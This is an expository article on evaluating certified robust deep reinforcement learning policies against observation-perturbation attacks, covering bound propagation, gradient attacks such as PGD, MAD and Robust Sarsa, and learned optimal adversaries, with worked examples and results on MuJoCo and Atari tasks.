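# Testing certified reinforcement learning policies against learned optimal adversaries

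## Perturbed observations, certified training and what an attack can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the program receives a description of the environment's current state, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy, and a small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can greatly alter its output. Since the late 2010s researchers have built training methods that limit this effect, some of them with mathematical proofs about what the network can output. Researchers usually test whether the resulting policies are robust by attacking them.

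An attack tries to lower the return, the total reward that a policy collects over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy π is then J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Results tables mostly report the undiscounted sum, averaged over about 50 episodes, so their numbers are not quite the same quantity as the J(π) in a theorem.

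### The observation adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem the formal setting that most later work uses. Their illustration is a car that plans its route from GPS. If the GPS reading is slightly off, the car has not moved, but its steering now suits a place where it isn't, and it may hit a wall. An observation adversary produces errors of this kind on purpose. One time step goes as follows:

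1. The environment is in its true state s, a list of numbers.
2. The adversary replaces s with a reading ŝ, in which no number differs from the true one by more than ε.
3. The policy receives ŝ and chooses an action.
4. The environment applies that action to the true state s, pays the reward and moves to the next state.

The perturbation budget ε limits the change to each coordinate separately (an ℓ∞ bound), so the adversary may shift every coordinate at once, and it has the full budget again at every step. The policy under attack, called the victim, is fixed after training. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule and looks only at the current state. This assumption does not weaken the adversary against a fixed victim without memory, because at least one optimal adversary has this form.

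*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An observation adversary changes only the observations. It cannot push the robot, change the mass of a leg or tamper with training, so a robot whose policy withstands shifted readings may still fall on a slippery floor.

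Testing such a policy requires distinguishing three returns. The natural return is what the victim collects with no adversary. The attacked return is what it collects under one particular adversary ν. The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any adversary within the budget can force. It is the minimum of J(π∘ν) over all such ν, where π∘ν is the policy acting on the readings that ν supplies.

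The 2020 paper has a small example in which natural return and worst-case return rank two policies in opposite orders. The environment has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving gives a reward of 1 in state 1, staying gives 1 in states 2 and 3, and everything else gives 0. The best policy moves out of state 1 and then stays, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose an adversary can report any state as any other. It reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the victim takes the wrong action everywhere and its return is 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability ignores the reported state, so its return is 50 with or without the adversary, which is half the best policy's natural return.

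That example has the weakness even though it involves no neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish failures that occur because the network extracts the wrong features from a slightly altered input from failures that are intrinsic to the policy and would remain if the network were perfect. They compute an exact policy for a small grid, using a table instead of a network, and it reaches its goal without trouble. An adversary that can shift the reported position by one square makes this policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers earlier readings almost cancels the effect of the same adversary.

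### Training with provable bounds

Certified training mainly addresses failures that come from the network. Its basic tool is bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute an interval that must contain the network's output for every reading within ε of the true one.

A single unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ outputs 0.5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. If each input can move by ε = 0.1 in either direction, the output can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so its interval is [0, 1]. The next layer takes that interval as its input range, and the calculation repeats up to the last layer. The final interval always contains every output the adversary can cause, but it is often too wide, and the excess builds up over many layers. For example, if two units both copy an input x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0 whatever the adversary does, but the interval calculation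 treats the two units as independent and returns [−2ε, 2ε].

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this fast version, interval bound propagation. Tighter versions use convex relaxation, which encloses each bend in the network's activation functions between simpler shapes and tracks more of the dependence between units. Zhang and colleagues say that an efficient relaxation takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary pass through the network.

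When a network scores a handful of separate actions, no allowed perturbation can change its decision if the lower end of the chosen action's interval lies above the upper end of every other action's interval. For a robot with continuous controls, the interval only limits how far each motor command can move. Networks from ordinary training do badly on the check for separate actions. On four Atari games, Oikarinen and colleagues list standard agents for which the share of provably unchanged actions is zero. Either allowed perturbations can change those decisions, or the intervals are too wide to show that they can't.

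Certified training deals with both possibilities by putting the intervals into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Oikarinen and colleagues write it as

L = κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv

where L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv is a loss computed from the ends of the intervals, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At κ = 1 the training is ordinary. At lower values the optimiser also has a reason to choose weights whose intervals are narrow, or at least do not overlap where an overlap could lead to a much worse action.

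Oikarinen and colleagues say their method is not a "certified defense" because it cannot give certificates for unseen data. Each interval applies only to the observation it was computed for. Training makes narrow intervals more likely at other observations, but a tester who wants a guarantee has to compute the bounds again at the states the policy visits during the test.

### The defences under test

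*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sorts defences into two families. Regularisation-based methods add a robustness term to the training loss. Attack-driven methods train the policy on episodes with an adversary present. Most defences in both families start from one of two standard algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how much the policy changes at each update and suits continuous controls. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each available action and picks the one with the highest value.

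SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, keeps the policy smooth by penalising the largest change in the action distribution that an allowed perturbation can cause. SA-DQN, from the same paper, penalises the network wherever a perturbation could lift another action's value above that of the action the network would otherwise choose. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, minimises either an upper bound on the training loss under attack or the overlap between the intervals of separate actions. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, introduced WocaR-RL, which uses the output bounds to find the actions that an adversary could induce. The method trains a second network to estimate the worst-case value that follows from those actions, then trains the policy to raise that estimate.

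Two attack-driven methods serve as comparisons, and neither comes with a proof. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries; Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the policy and an adversary network in turns. PA-ATLA, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), does the same with a different learned adversary that uses knowledge of the victim's network.

Each of these names covers variants whose differences matter to a tester. SA-PPO needs the largest change that any perturbation can cause. Zhang and colleagues find it either with convex relaxation, which gives a provable bound, or with a noisy gradient search, which does not. Only the convex version is certified training, and the same holds for SA-DQN. On the game Pong, every action in the test episodes was provably unchanged for the convex version of SA-DQN, compared with none for the gradient-trained version.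 The strongest ATLA variant gives the policy a memory and adds the SA smoothness penalty, again with gradient search, because convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for networks with memory. Sun and colleagues list this variant simply as ATLA-PPO.

### Bounds from above and from below

For a given victim, task and budget, the returns stand in a fixed order:

certified lower bound ≤ worst-case return ≤ attacked return under any allowed adversary

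The right-hand inequality holds because the worst-case return is defined as the minimum over all allowed adversaries. Any adversary a tester runs is one of these, so the return under it is at least the worst-case return. A proof, where one exists, establishes the left-hand inequality.

Suppose a victim has a natural return of 3,000 and the first attack brings it down to 2,800. The worst-case return is then at most 2,800, but it could be 900 or even negative. If a second attack brings the return down to 900, the first bound was correct but uninformative. Further attacks can lower the upper bound but not raise it, and no number of failed attacks establishes a lower bound. Oikarinen and colleagues recall a study of image classification in which more advanced attacks broke all 13 published defences it examined. Comparisons between defences are also unreliable. If defence A keeps a return of 2,000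 under some attack and defence B keeps 1,500, A may still have the lower worst-case return, because the attack may happen to work better against B.

For a fixed victim in a small environment with known rules, testers can compute the worst-case return. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating a table of values converges to it. When the victim is a neural network and the environment is a physics simulator, such a table is impractical, so testers train an adversary instead. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this attack, put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their trained adversaries, because a network only approximates the best adversary. Liang and colleagues add that such training may not converge, in which case the return under attack makes the victim look more robust than it is.

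Sampling error also matters, because the inequality holds for expected returns, while published figures are averages over a limited number of episodes, sometimes with standard deviations in the hundreds or above a thousand. A measured average can fall below the true expected return by chance. This is most likely when a tester runs many adversaries and reports the lowest average, so the tester should evaluate that adversary again on new episodes.

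Certificates err in the opposite direction. A loose calculation gives a lower bound far below the true value, so a low certificate does not show that the policy is weak. A more common mistake is to treat a proof about single decisions as a proof about the return. Most proofs in this field show that, at a given observation, the action cannot change, or cannot change by more than a certain amount. The return depends on the whole sequence of decisions. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, an attack that changes one early action can put the agent on a completely different trajectory. Even if 99 per cent of a victim's actions are provably fixed, changing one of the others may be enough to ruin the return. Liang and colleagues give the example of a walker with two safe routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes have the same return without an attack, and both policies may have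 equally narrow output intervals, but on the route near the bomb a very small deviation is enough to cause disaster. Small deviations also take the victim to states that it would never visit without an attack, where nobody has computed a bound.

In special cases, certifying a policy's decisions also certifies its return. On Pong, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that no action changed in any frame of the test episodes, which also guaranteed the score of those episodes. In 2020 they thought a certified return was impossible for most tasks because the environments are so complex, but that view now looks too strong. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a search through every action sequence that the intervals allow. It yields a true lower bound on the return when policy and environment are both deterministic, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The equation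 underlying WocaR-RL has a lower bound as its solution, but the trained network only estimates that solution and so does not provide a certificate. Liang and colleagues also mention work by Kumar and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues that certifies trained policies through randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the readings. A further theorem relates the loss of return that an adversary can cause to the largest change it can make in the policy.

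### The test tasks

Nearly all the evidence comes from two groups of simulated tasks. In the standard tasks of MuJoCo, a physics simulator, a policy sends motor commands to make a jointed body run forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. The observation is a short list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. The table lists the budgets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021 and Sun and colleagues kept, with the natural return of an ordinary PPO victim for scale.

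| Task | Numbers in the observation | Usual budget ε | Natural return, ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 |

The budget applies after normalisation, which puts the different sensors on a common scale, so 0.075 is not in metres or radians. It also limits each coordinate separately, so the same ε allows a larger total change when an observation has more coordinates. The adversary can move a Hopper observation, which has 11 coordinates, by a straight-line distance of at most 0.075 × √11, about 0.25, and an Ant observation, which has 111, by at most 0.15 × √111, about 1.58.

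Perturbation budgets also differ between papers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested Ant at 0.2, using a different training algorithm, and Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Walker2d agents for 0.075 instead of the usual 0.05. Returns under attack are not comparable across budgets, and a victim's failure above its training budget contradicts no robustness claim made for it.

The other group consists of Atari video games, which the policy plays from the screen's pixels, with at most 18 joystick actions. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues used Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and later papers on defences often use the same four. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while a good RoadRunner agent scores more than 40,000. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the usual budget is 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image. Tests of robust agents go up to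 3/255 or 5/255. Against undefended agents, Sun and colleagues use a much smaller budget, 0.0002 on Pong, which is about a twentieth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't store so small a change, so the adversary has to alter the numbers after the program has read and rescaled the screen.

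## Gradient attacks on single decisions: PGD, MAD and Robust Sarsa

The simplest way to get an upper bound on a victim's worst-case return is to attack each decision separately. At every time step, the attack program takes the true state s and searches the allowed readings for one, ŝ, that makes the victim's next action bad by some measure. It passes ŝ to the victim and starts a new search at the next step. To guide the search, the program keeps the network's weights fixed and computes a gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each coordinate of the reading would make the action worse. PGD, MAD and Robust Sarsa all work this way and differ mainly in how they measure a bad action.

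### FGSM and PGD

Huang and colleagues carried the oldest of these attacks over from image classification in 2017, as Sun and colleagues recount. It applies to victims that choose among separate actions. Let a* be the action that the victim prefers at the true state. The attack lowers the probability of a*, or equivalently raises the loss L(ŝ) = −log π(a*|ŝ). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

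ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1, so every coordinate moves by the full budget. Suppose the score of a* exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3 + 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the changes to two coordinates of the reading. With ε = 0.1, FGSM sets x₁ to −0.1 and x₂ to 0.1. The gap falls by 0.5, to −0.2, and the victim switches to the other action. Because the gap is linear in x₁ and x₂, no allowed perturbation can lower it further.

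A neural network is only roughly linear, even close to s, so the gradient at s may point the wrong way once the reading has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes K smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each:

s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = s⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(s⁽ᵏ⁾)), starting from s⁽⁰⁾ = s

If a step would move the reading outside the budget, the program clips it back. Zhang and colleagues set η = ε/K in their 2020 attacks on DQN, so the steps together cannot exceed ε. A DQN victim has no action probabilities, so the attack converts the network's action values into probabilities. Ten steps at a budget of 1/255 cut the average score of ordinary DQN agents from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist.

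This attack succeeds whenever the victim changes its action, even if the new action is harmless. Sun and colleagues compared it with an attack that steers a DQN victim towards the action with the lowest value according to its own network. On RoadRunner, lowering the probability of a* reduced the return from 46,278 to 17,012, while steering towards the lowest-valued action reduced it to 5,765. On Pong, lowering the probability of a* did more damage, leaving a score of −10 compared with 14 for steering. Neither attack is reliably stronger, even against victims trained with the same algorithm.

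### Maximal action difference

A PPO victim that controls a robot does not choose from a list. Its network outputs the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution over motor commands, with a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state. For such victims Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack (MAD), which looks for the reading that changes the whole action distribution most:

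maximise D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)) over all ŝ within the budget

The KL divergence D_KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the terms that compare the covariances cancel and leave

D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

When Σ is diagonal, this divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the motor commands, each divided by that motor's variance. A shift of 0.2 contributes 2 to the divergence if the motor's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.08 if it is 0.5. MAD thus concentrates on the motors to which the policy adds little noise. In the MuJoCo tests by Sun and colleagues, the victim applies its mean command without noise, so Σ can only affect the attack's weighting. When a deterministic victim has no Σ, Zhang and colleagues use the identity matrix,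 which weights all motors equally.

MAD is closely related to the attack by Huang and colleagues, which minimises the density of the policy's preferred command. For a Gaussian policy, that command is the mean, μ(s). When Σ is fixed, the negative logarithm of the density that π(·|ŝ) assigns to μ(s) equals the divergence above plus a constant, so minimising the density is the same as maximising the divergence.

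PGD needs one change before it can optimise this objective. The divergence is zero at ŝ = s and cannot be negative, so the true state is its minimum, and the gradient there is zero. Take a victim with one input, one output and a standard deviation of 1, whose mean command is μ(s) = 3s. The divergence is 4.5(ŝ − s)² and its gradient is 9(ŝ − s). At ŝ = s the gradient is 0, the sign function returns 0 and the reading never moves. At ŝ = s + 0.001 the gradient is 0.009, and the sign step already pushes the reading outwards by a full η. Any small displacement is enough to start the search. Zhang and colleagues provide it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient search with added noise:

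1. Start at the true state s.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the current reading and add Gaussian noise, scaled by √(2/(βη)), to every coordinate.
3. Move each coordinate by η in the direction of the sign of the result.
4. Clip the reading to the budget and return to step 2, for T steps in all.

A random starting point inside the budget would serve the same purpose. An implementation with neither noise nor a random start outputs the true state every time, so the attacked return equals the natural return.

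Too much noise also spoils the attack. The 2020 paper calls β an inverse temperature in the formula but a temperature when it gives the training value, 10⁻⁵. If a tester uses that value in step 2 with ten steps at Hopper's budget (η = 0.0075), the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,000, which would almost certainly swamp the gradient and turn MAD into a random attack. The tester can check for this by comparing the divergence before and after the search.

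Even a correct search may stop at a local maximum, so the divergence it finds is only a lower bound on the largest possible one. MAD's objective also does not include reward, so a large change in a motor command may not lower the victim's return. In the 2020 tests, an ordinary PPO victim on Walker2d had a natural return of 4,620. MAD lowered it only to 4,469, close to the 4,480 under random perturbations, so a test that used only MAD would have made the victim look robust. Robust Sarsa lowered the return to 914.

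### The critic attack

An attack that takes account of reward needs an estimate of what each action is worth. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A network that estimates it is a critic. The critic attack, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Pattanaik and colleagues (writing in 2018), uses the critic that the victim learned alongside its policy. In the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give, it repeats the step

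s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = s⁽ᵏ⁾ − η · sign(∇Q(s, π(s⁽ᵏ⁾))), starting from s⁽⁰⁾ = s

where the gradient is with respect to s⁽ᵏ⁾. The two arguments of Q play different roles. The first stays at the true state, because the environment will apply the action there. The second is the action that the victim chooses after seeing the false reading. The gradient therefore runs through the action only: how Q changes with the action, multiplied by how the action changes with the reading.

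The original version used the false reading both as the policy's input and as the state at which Q was evaluated. Such a search tends to find readings that describe a bad situation, such as a robot about to fall. But the robot is actually standing safely, and the right response to an imminent fall may do it little harm. Pattanaik and colleagues partly made up for this by sampling points along the gradient direction and keeping the one with the lowest Q at the true state. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected gradient more successful.

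PPO has the same problem because it learns only a state value V(s) and has no Q to attack. For PPO victims, Zhang and colleagues had to make the critic attack minimise V(ŝ), which again finds readings that describe bad situations. On Walker2d, the attack reduced the victim's return only from 4,620 to 4,589. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 numbers in its observation, the return rose from 5,271 to 5,495 under attack. The rise is probably chance, since the natural returns had a standard deviation of more than 1,000, but the attack clearly did no damage.

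The critic attack can be strong when it uses a genuine Q function. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a training algorithm for continuous controls, learns one. On Ant, at the larger budget of 0.2, the attack cut an ordinary DDPG victim's reward from 1,487 to 187. On Hopper, the reward fell only from 3,302 to 2,504. The difference may come from the quality of the critics, since a poorly trained critic gives the attack poor directions. A tester may not have a critic, because a finished policy runs without one and its developers need not release it.

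### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa (RS), also from the 2020 paper, removes this dependence by training a new critic for the victim under test. The victim is fixed, so the tester can run it without attack and record five things at each step: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The initials spell Sarsa, the name of the classical learning rule for such data. For one recorded step the loss is

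[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

where the maximum is over all actions â close to a, and the training adds the loss up over a batch of steps. The first term makes the critic consistent with the recorded rewards: the value of a step should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the next one. The second term penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

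The penalty matters because the attack searches the critic for low values. The victim takes roughly one action in each state, so the recorded data contain little information about neighbouring actions, and an unconstrained network may predict a sharp drop in value where the true value is almost flat. Gradient steps would then move towards the false drop and produce an action that does no harm. For actions on a scale from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood of 0.05 in each direction, and they widen the neighbourhood gradually during training. They compute an upper bound on the maximum by convex relaxation, which is also the main tool of certified training.

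Once the critic is trained, RS uses it to run the corrected critic attack. At every decision, the attack takes K gradient steps towards a reading ŝ for which Q(s, π(ŝ)) is low. Zhang and colleagues train critics with several values of λ and keep the critic whose attack produces the lowest return.

They also ran the attack without the smoothness penalty to measure the penalty's contribution. Against ordinary PPO victims, the plain Sarsa critic left returns of 2,757 on Hopper and 2,225 on Walker2d, while the smooth one left 779 and 914. On Humanoid the plain critic was stronger, with 716 against 1,036. Against ordinary DDPG victims it was slightly stronger on two of five tasks, Reacher (a simulated arm that reaches for a target) and Walker2d. Because the plain critic sometimes wins, it makes sense to include λ = 0 (no penalty) among the settings tried, which takes little extra work.

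A hybrid attack, RS+MAD, minimises a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative divergence. It often gives the lowest return of all, but testing with only a few attacks can be misleading. In InvertedPendulum, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DDPG victim attacked at a budget of 0.3 kept its full score of 1,000 under random perturbations, the critic attack, MAD, plain Sarsa and RS+MAD, but scored 92 under RS.

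### Results on undefended victims

Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO victims on the four standard MuJoCo tasks, at the usual budgets and for 50 episodes each. They list MAD as MaxDiff.

| Task | Natural return | Random perturbations | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 |
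| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 |

With the same budget of 0.15, random perturbations reduced the victim's return on Ant by about 7 per cent, MAD by 69 per cent and RS by 95 per cent. RS is the strongest of the three in every row. This order does not hold for other victims. MAD was stronger against the DDPG victim on Ant, reducing its return to 180, compared with 336 under RS.

Sampling error could explain some of the differences. On Walker2d, episode returns under MAD and under random perturbations both had standard deviations of around 1,200, so each average has a standard error of about 170, and the gap of 138 between them could easily be due to chance. The two papers' figures for random attacks on Hopper are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues report the same natural return and standard deviation as Sun and colleagues, which suggests the same victim, but under random perturbations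 they measured 2,915 where Sun and colleagues measured 2,101, a gap of more than five standard errors. Most likely the two groups generated or applied the perturbations differently. A tester who compares figures across papers should first check that the same attack on the same victim gives the same result.

All these attacks need the victim's network, because they compute gradients through it. Beyond that, their requirements vary.

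| Attack | What the tester needs | Preparation | Gradient steps per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Policy or Q-network with separate actions | None | 1 |
| PGD | Policy or Q-network with separate actions | None | K, for example 10 |
| MAD | Policy network | None | T |
| Critic attack | Policy network and the Q-network from training | None | K |
| RS | Policy network, and a simulator that reports rewards | Run the victim and train a critic, once for each λ | K |

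The gradient steps take little compute on MuJoCo, where the policy networks are small. When Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of the same noisy search inside training, total training time did not rise tenfold, because the simulator took most of the time in many environments. The most compute-intensive part of RS is training several critics, and each new victim needs its own.

### Why the worst decision now may not give the worst return

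RS uses a value function to account for reward, which MAD and PGD leave out. Even with a perfect critic and a gradient search that never fails, RS can miss the worst-case return, as a small example without discounting shows.

An episode starts in state A. Without an attack, the victim goes right, collects +10 and the episode ends. The adversary can shift the reading at A to make the victim either wait, which earns 0 now and a safe +8 afterwards, or go left, which earns +1 now and leads to state B. At B the victim would collect +9 and finish, but the adversary can shift the reading there too, making the victim enter a trap with a reward of −20.

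| Action at A | Reward now | Return if the attack stops after A | Return if the attack goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 8 |
| Left | +1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 − 20 = −19 |

An adversary that minimises the immediate reward makes the victim wait, since waiting gives 0 and the other actions give 1 or 10, and the episode yields 8. An adversary with a perfect critic of the unattacked victim compares the values in the third column. Going left has the same value as going right, 10, because an unattacked victim collects +9 at B. Waiting has the lowest value, so this adversary also makes the victim wait, and the episode again yields 8.

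Backward induction works from the end of the episode to the beginning. At B the adversary can choose between 9 and −20, so the value of B under attack is −20. At A the choices are worth 10 for right, 0 + 8 = 8 for waiting and 1 − 20 = −19 for left. The adversary therefore makes the victim go left, then sends it into the trap. The worst-case return is −19, so an evaluation that reported 8 would be 27 points too high.

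The table of values that Zhang and colleagues prove converges to the worst-case return follows the same rule. The lowest value that an adversary can force at a state is the minimum, over all allowed readings, of the expected reward plus the discounted lowest value that it can force at the next state. RS uses almost the same expression, but its critic gives the next state's value for a victim that is no longer under attack.

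Better engineering of RS therefore does not close the gap. Training the critic on more data would only confirm that going left is worth 10 to an unattacked victim, and more gradient steps would only find the reading that makes the victim wait more reliably. RS's choice would be optimal if the adversary could shift only one reading, the one at A. But the budget renews at every step, so an early perturbation that gains the adversary nothing by itself can still lead the victim to a state where a later one does great damage.

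MAD's effect in the example depends on how the victim encodes its actions. If a single motor command encodes all three actions, with right at +1, waiting at 0 and left at −1, the largest shift from right is to left. MAD then leads the victim to B, changes its action again there and reaches a return of −19 by accident. If the codes for waiting and left are swapped, MAD makes the victim wait, for a return of 8, even though the rewards and the trap are the same.

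Sun and colleagues call attacks on single decisions myopic. They sort existing attacks into four types and prove that each type may miss the strongest adversary in some situations. The proof does not show how often this matters on real tasks, but Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence in their 2021 paper. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS makes an ordinary victim stop moving, which leaves a small positive return, less than a tenth of its return without an attack. An adversary with the same budget that learns to plan over the whole episode makes the same victims run backwards, with a large negative return. RS therefore missed a much stronger attack on both tasks, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, since an inaccurate critic or a stuck gradient search may also have weakened RS.

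## Training an adversary by reinforcement learning

Robust Sarsa estimates the value of the next state as if the attack were about to stop. An adversary avoids this error if it learns from episodes in which the attack continues. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built an attack that learns this way, which Sun and colleagues later named SA-RL. The attack trains a second neural network by trial and error to output the perturbations, and the network receives more reward when the victim receives less.

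### Merging the victim with its environment

Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, rewards and a probability for each next state. The next state and reward may depend only on the current state and action. The victim's own task is a Markov decision process. Let p(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a takes the environment from s to s′, and R(s, a, s′) the expected reward for that move.

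Lemma 1 in the 2021 paper, which Zhang and colleagues first proved in 2020, constructs another process for the adversary. Its state is still the true state s, but its action is the reading ŝ that the victim will receive. The victim, with its fixed policy π, becomes part of the environment. The probability of reaching s′ is then

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

The false reading appears only in π and the true state only in p.

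When the victim collects r, the adversary collects −r. Its expected reward for a move from s to s′ is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)]

The formula divides by the probability of reaching s′ because it averages the reward only over moves that end there, and some actions are more likely than others to do so. Suppose a reading makes the victim choose action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. A leads to s′ half the time, for a reward of 4, and B always leads there, for a reward of 1. The victim reaches s′ with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Its expected reward given that it reaches s′ is (0.8 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 × 1)/0.6 = 3, so the adversary's is −3.

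This reward applies to readings within the budget. For any other reading, the adversary receives a constant C, low enough that breaking the budget always reduces its total reward. Zhang and colleagues derive the required bound on C in their 2020 proof. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an adversary that stays within the budget receives at least −100 in total. An adversary that breaks the budget once receives C and, at best, 0 from then on. Any C below −100 therefore rules out a violation.

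The adversary is now a policy in an ordinary decision process, and an optimal adversary reduces the victim's return to its worst case. If the number of states is finite and the discount factor is below 1, textbook results guarantee that a single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. Continuous states require mild extra assumptions.

The argument depends on the victim being fixed and memoryless. If the victim kept learning, π would change, and the transition probabilities p̂ would change with it. If the victim's action depended on earlier readings, the current state and reading would not be enough to determine those probabilities. The argument still holds if the victim chooses its actions at random, because π(a|ŝ) is already a probability.

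McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the construction to adversaries that can also alter the true state, the action or the reward. They prove that the time needed to compute an optimal attack grows only polynomially with the size of the tables that describe the environment and the victim. This helps testers in principle, but the tables can be enormous. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 coordinates into ten levels gives 10¹¹ states. Finding even an approximately optimal defence against altered observations is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

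Tables also require transition probabilities, which a tester seldom knows. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) faced the same difficulty in *Adversarial Policies*, where they attacked a victim by controlling its opponent in a two-player game. Fixing the victim reduced the game to a single-player decision process, but its transition probabilities were unknown because the victim was a black box. Their attacker therefore had to learn from experience, as does the attacker in SA-RL.

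### The training loop

SA-RL starts with an untrained adversary network and repeats these steps:

1. The adversary network receives the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. The program draws a perturbation Δ from it.
2. The program adds Δ to s and clips every coordinate to the budget, which gives the reading ŝ.
3. The victim receives ŝ and chooses an action.
4. The environment applies the action to the true state and returns the reward r and the next state s′.
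5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
6. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary's weights, and the next batch begins.

Clipping keeps every output within the budget, so the constant C is unnecessary. The program stores the unclipped Δ, so clipping also counts as part of the adversary's environment. This suits PPO, whose update compares the probability of the drawn Δ under the old and new weights.

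PPO trains a value network alongside the adversary, using episodes under attack, to estimate the reward still to come from each state. In the trap example, the value network would learn to assign state B a value of −20 for the victim, whereas a perfect RS critic would assign it 9. PPO would then favour perturbations that lead the victim to B.

To train the adversary, a tester must be able to see the true state and the reward, replace the victim's readings, and run the victim for a very large number of steps. The tester doesn't need the victim's gradients, weights or critic, so SA-RL can attack a victim whose gradients are useless, for instance because its software rounds every reading before passing it to the network.

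Training one adversary takes little compute on MuJoCo, where both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. Sun and colleagues report average training times of 1.76 hours for two million steps on HalfCheetah and 4.88 hours for five million on Ant, using GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Once trained, the adversary makes each decision with a single pass through its own network and no gradient search.

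The reward in step 5 can differ from −r. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an adversary that earns 1 whenever the victim's action matches a chosen target policy. A tester could use such a reward to look for a specific dangerous behaviour, but the resulting return would only be an upper bound on the worst-case return, possibly a loose one.

### A trap without a neural network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the lemma on their small grid. The victim's policy is a table computed by policy iteration, an exact method for small problems. The victim earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and −1 for entering a trap. The adversary may report the victim's position as any of the four squares next to the true one, and the best such adversary keeps the victim from ever reaching the target.

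Zhang and colleagues give the victim's return as −∞. This must be the undiscounted sum over an endless episode, because with their discount factor of 0.9, even hitting a trap at every step would give a return of only −10.

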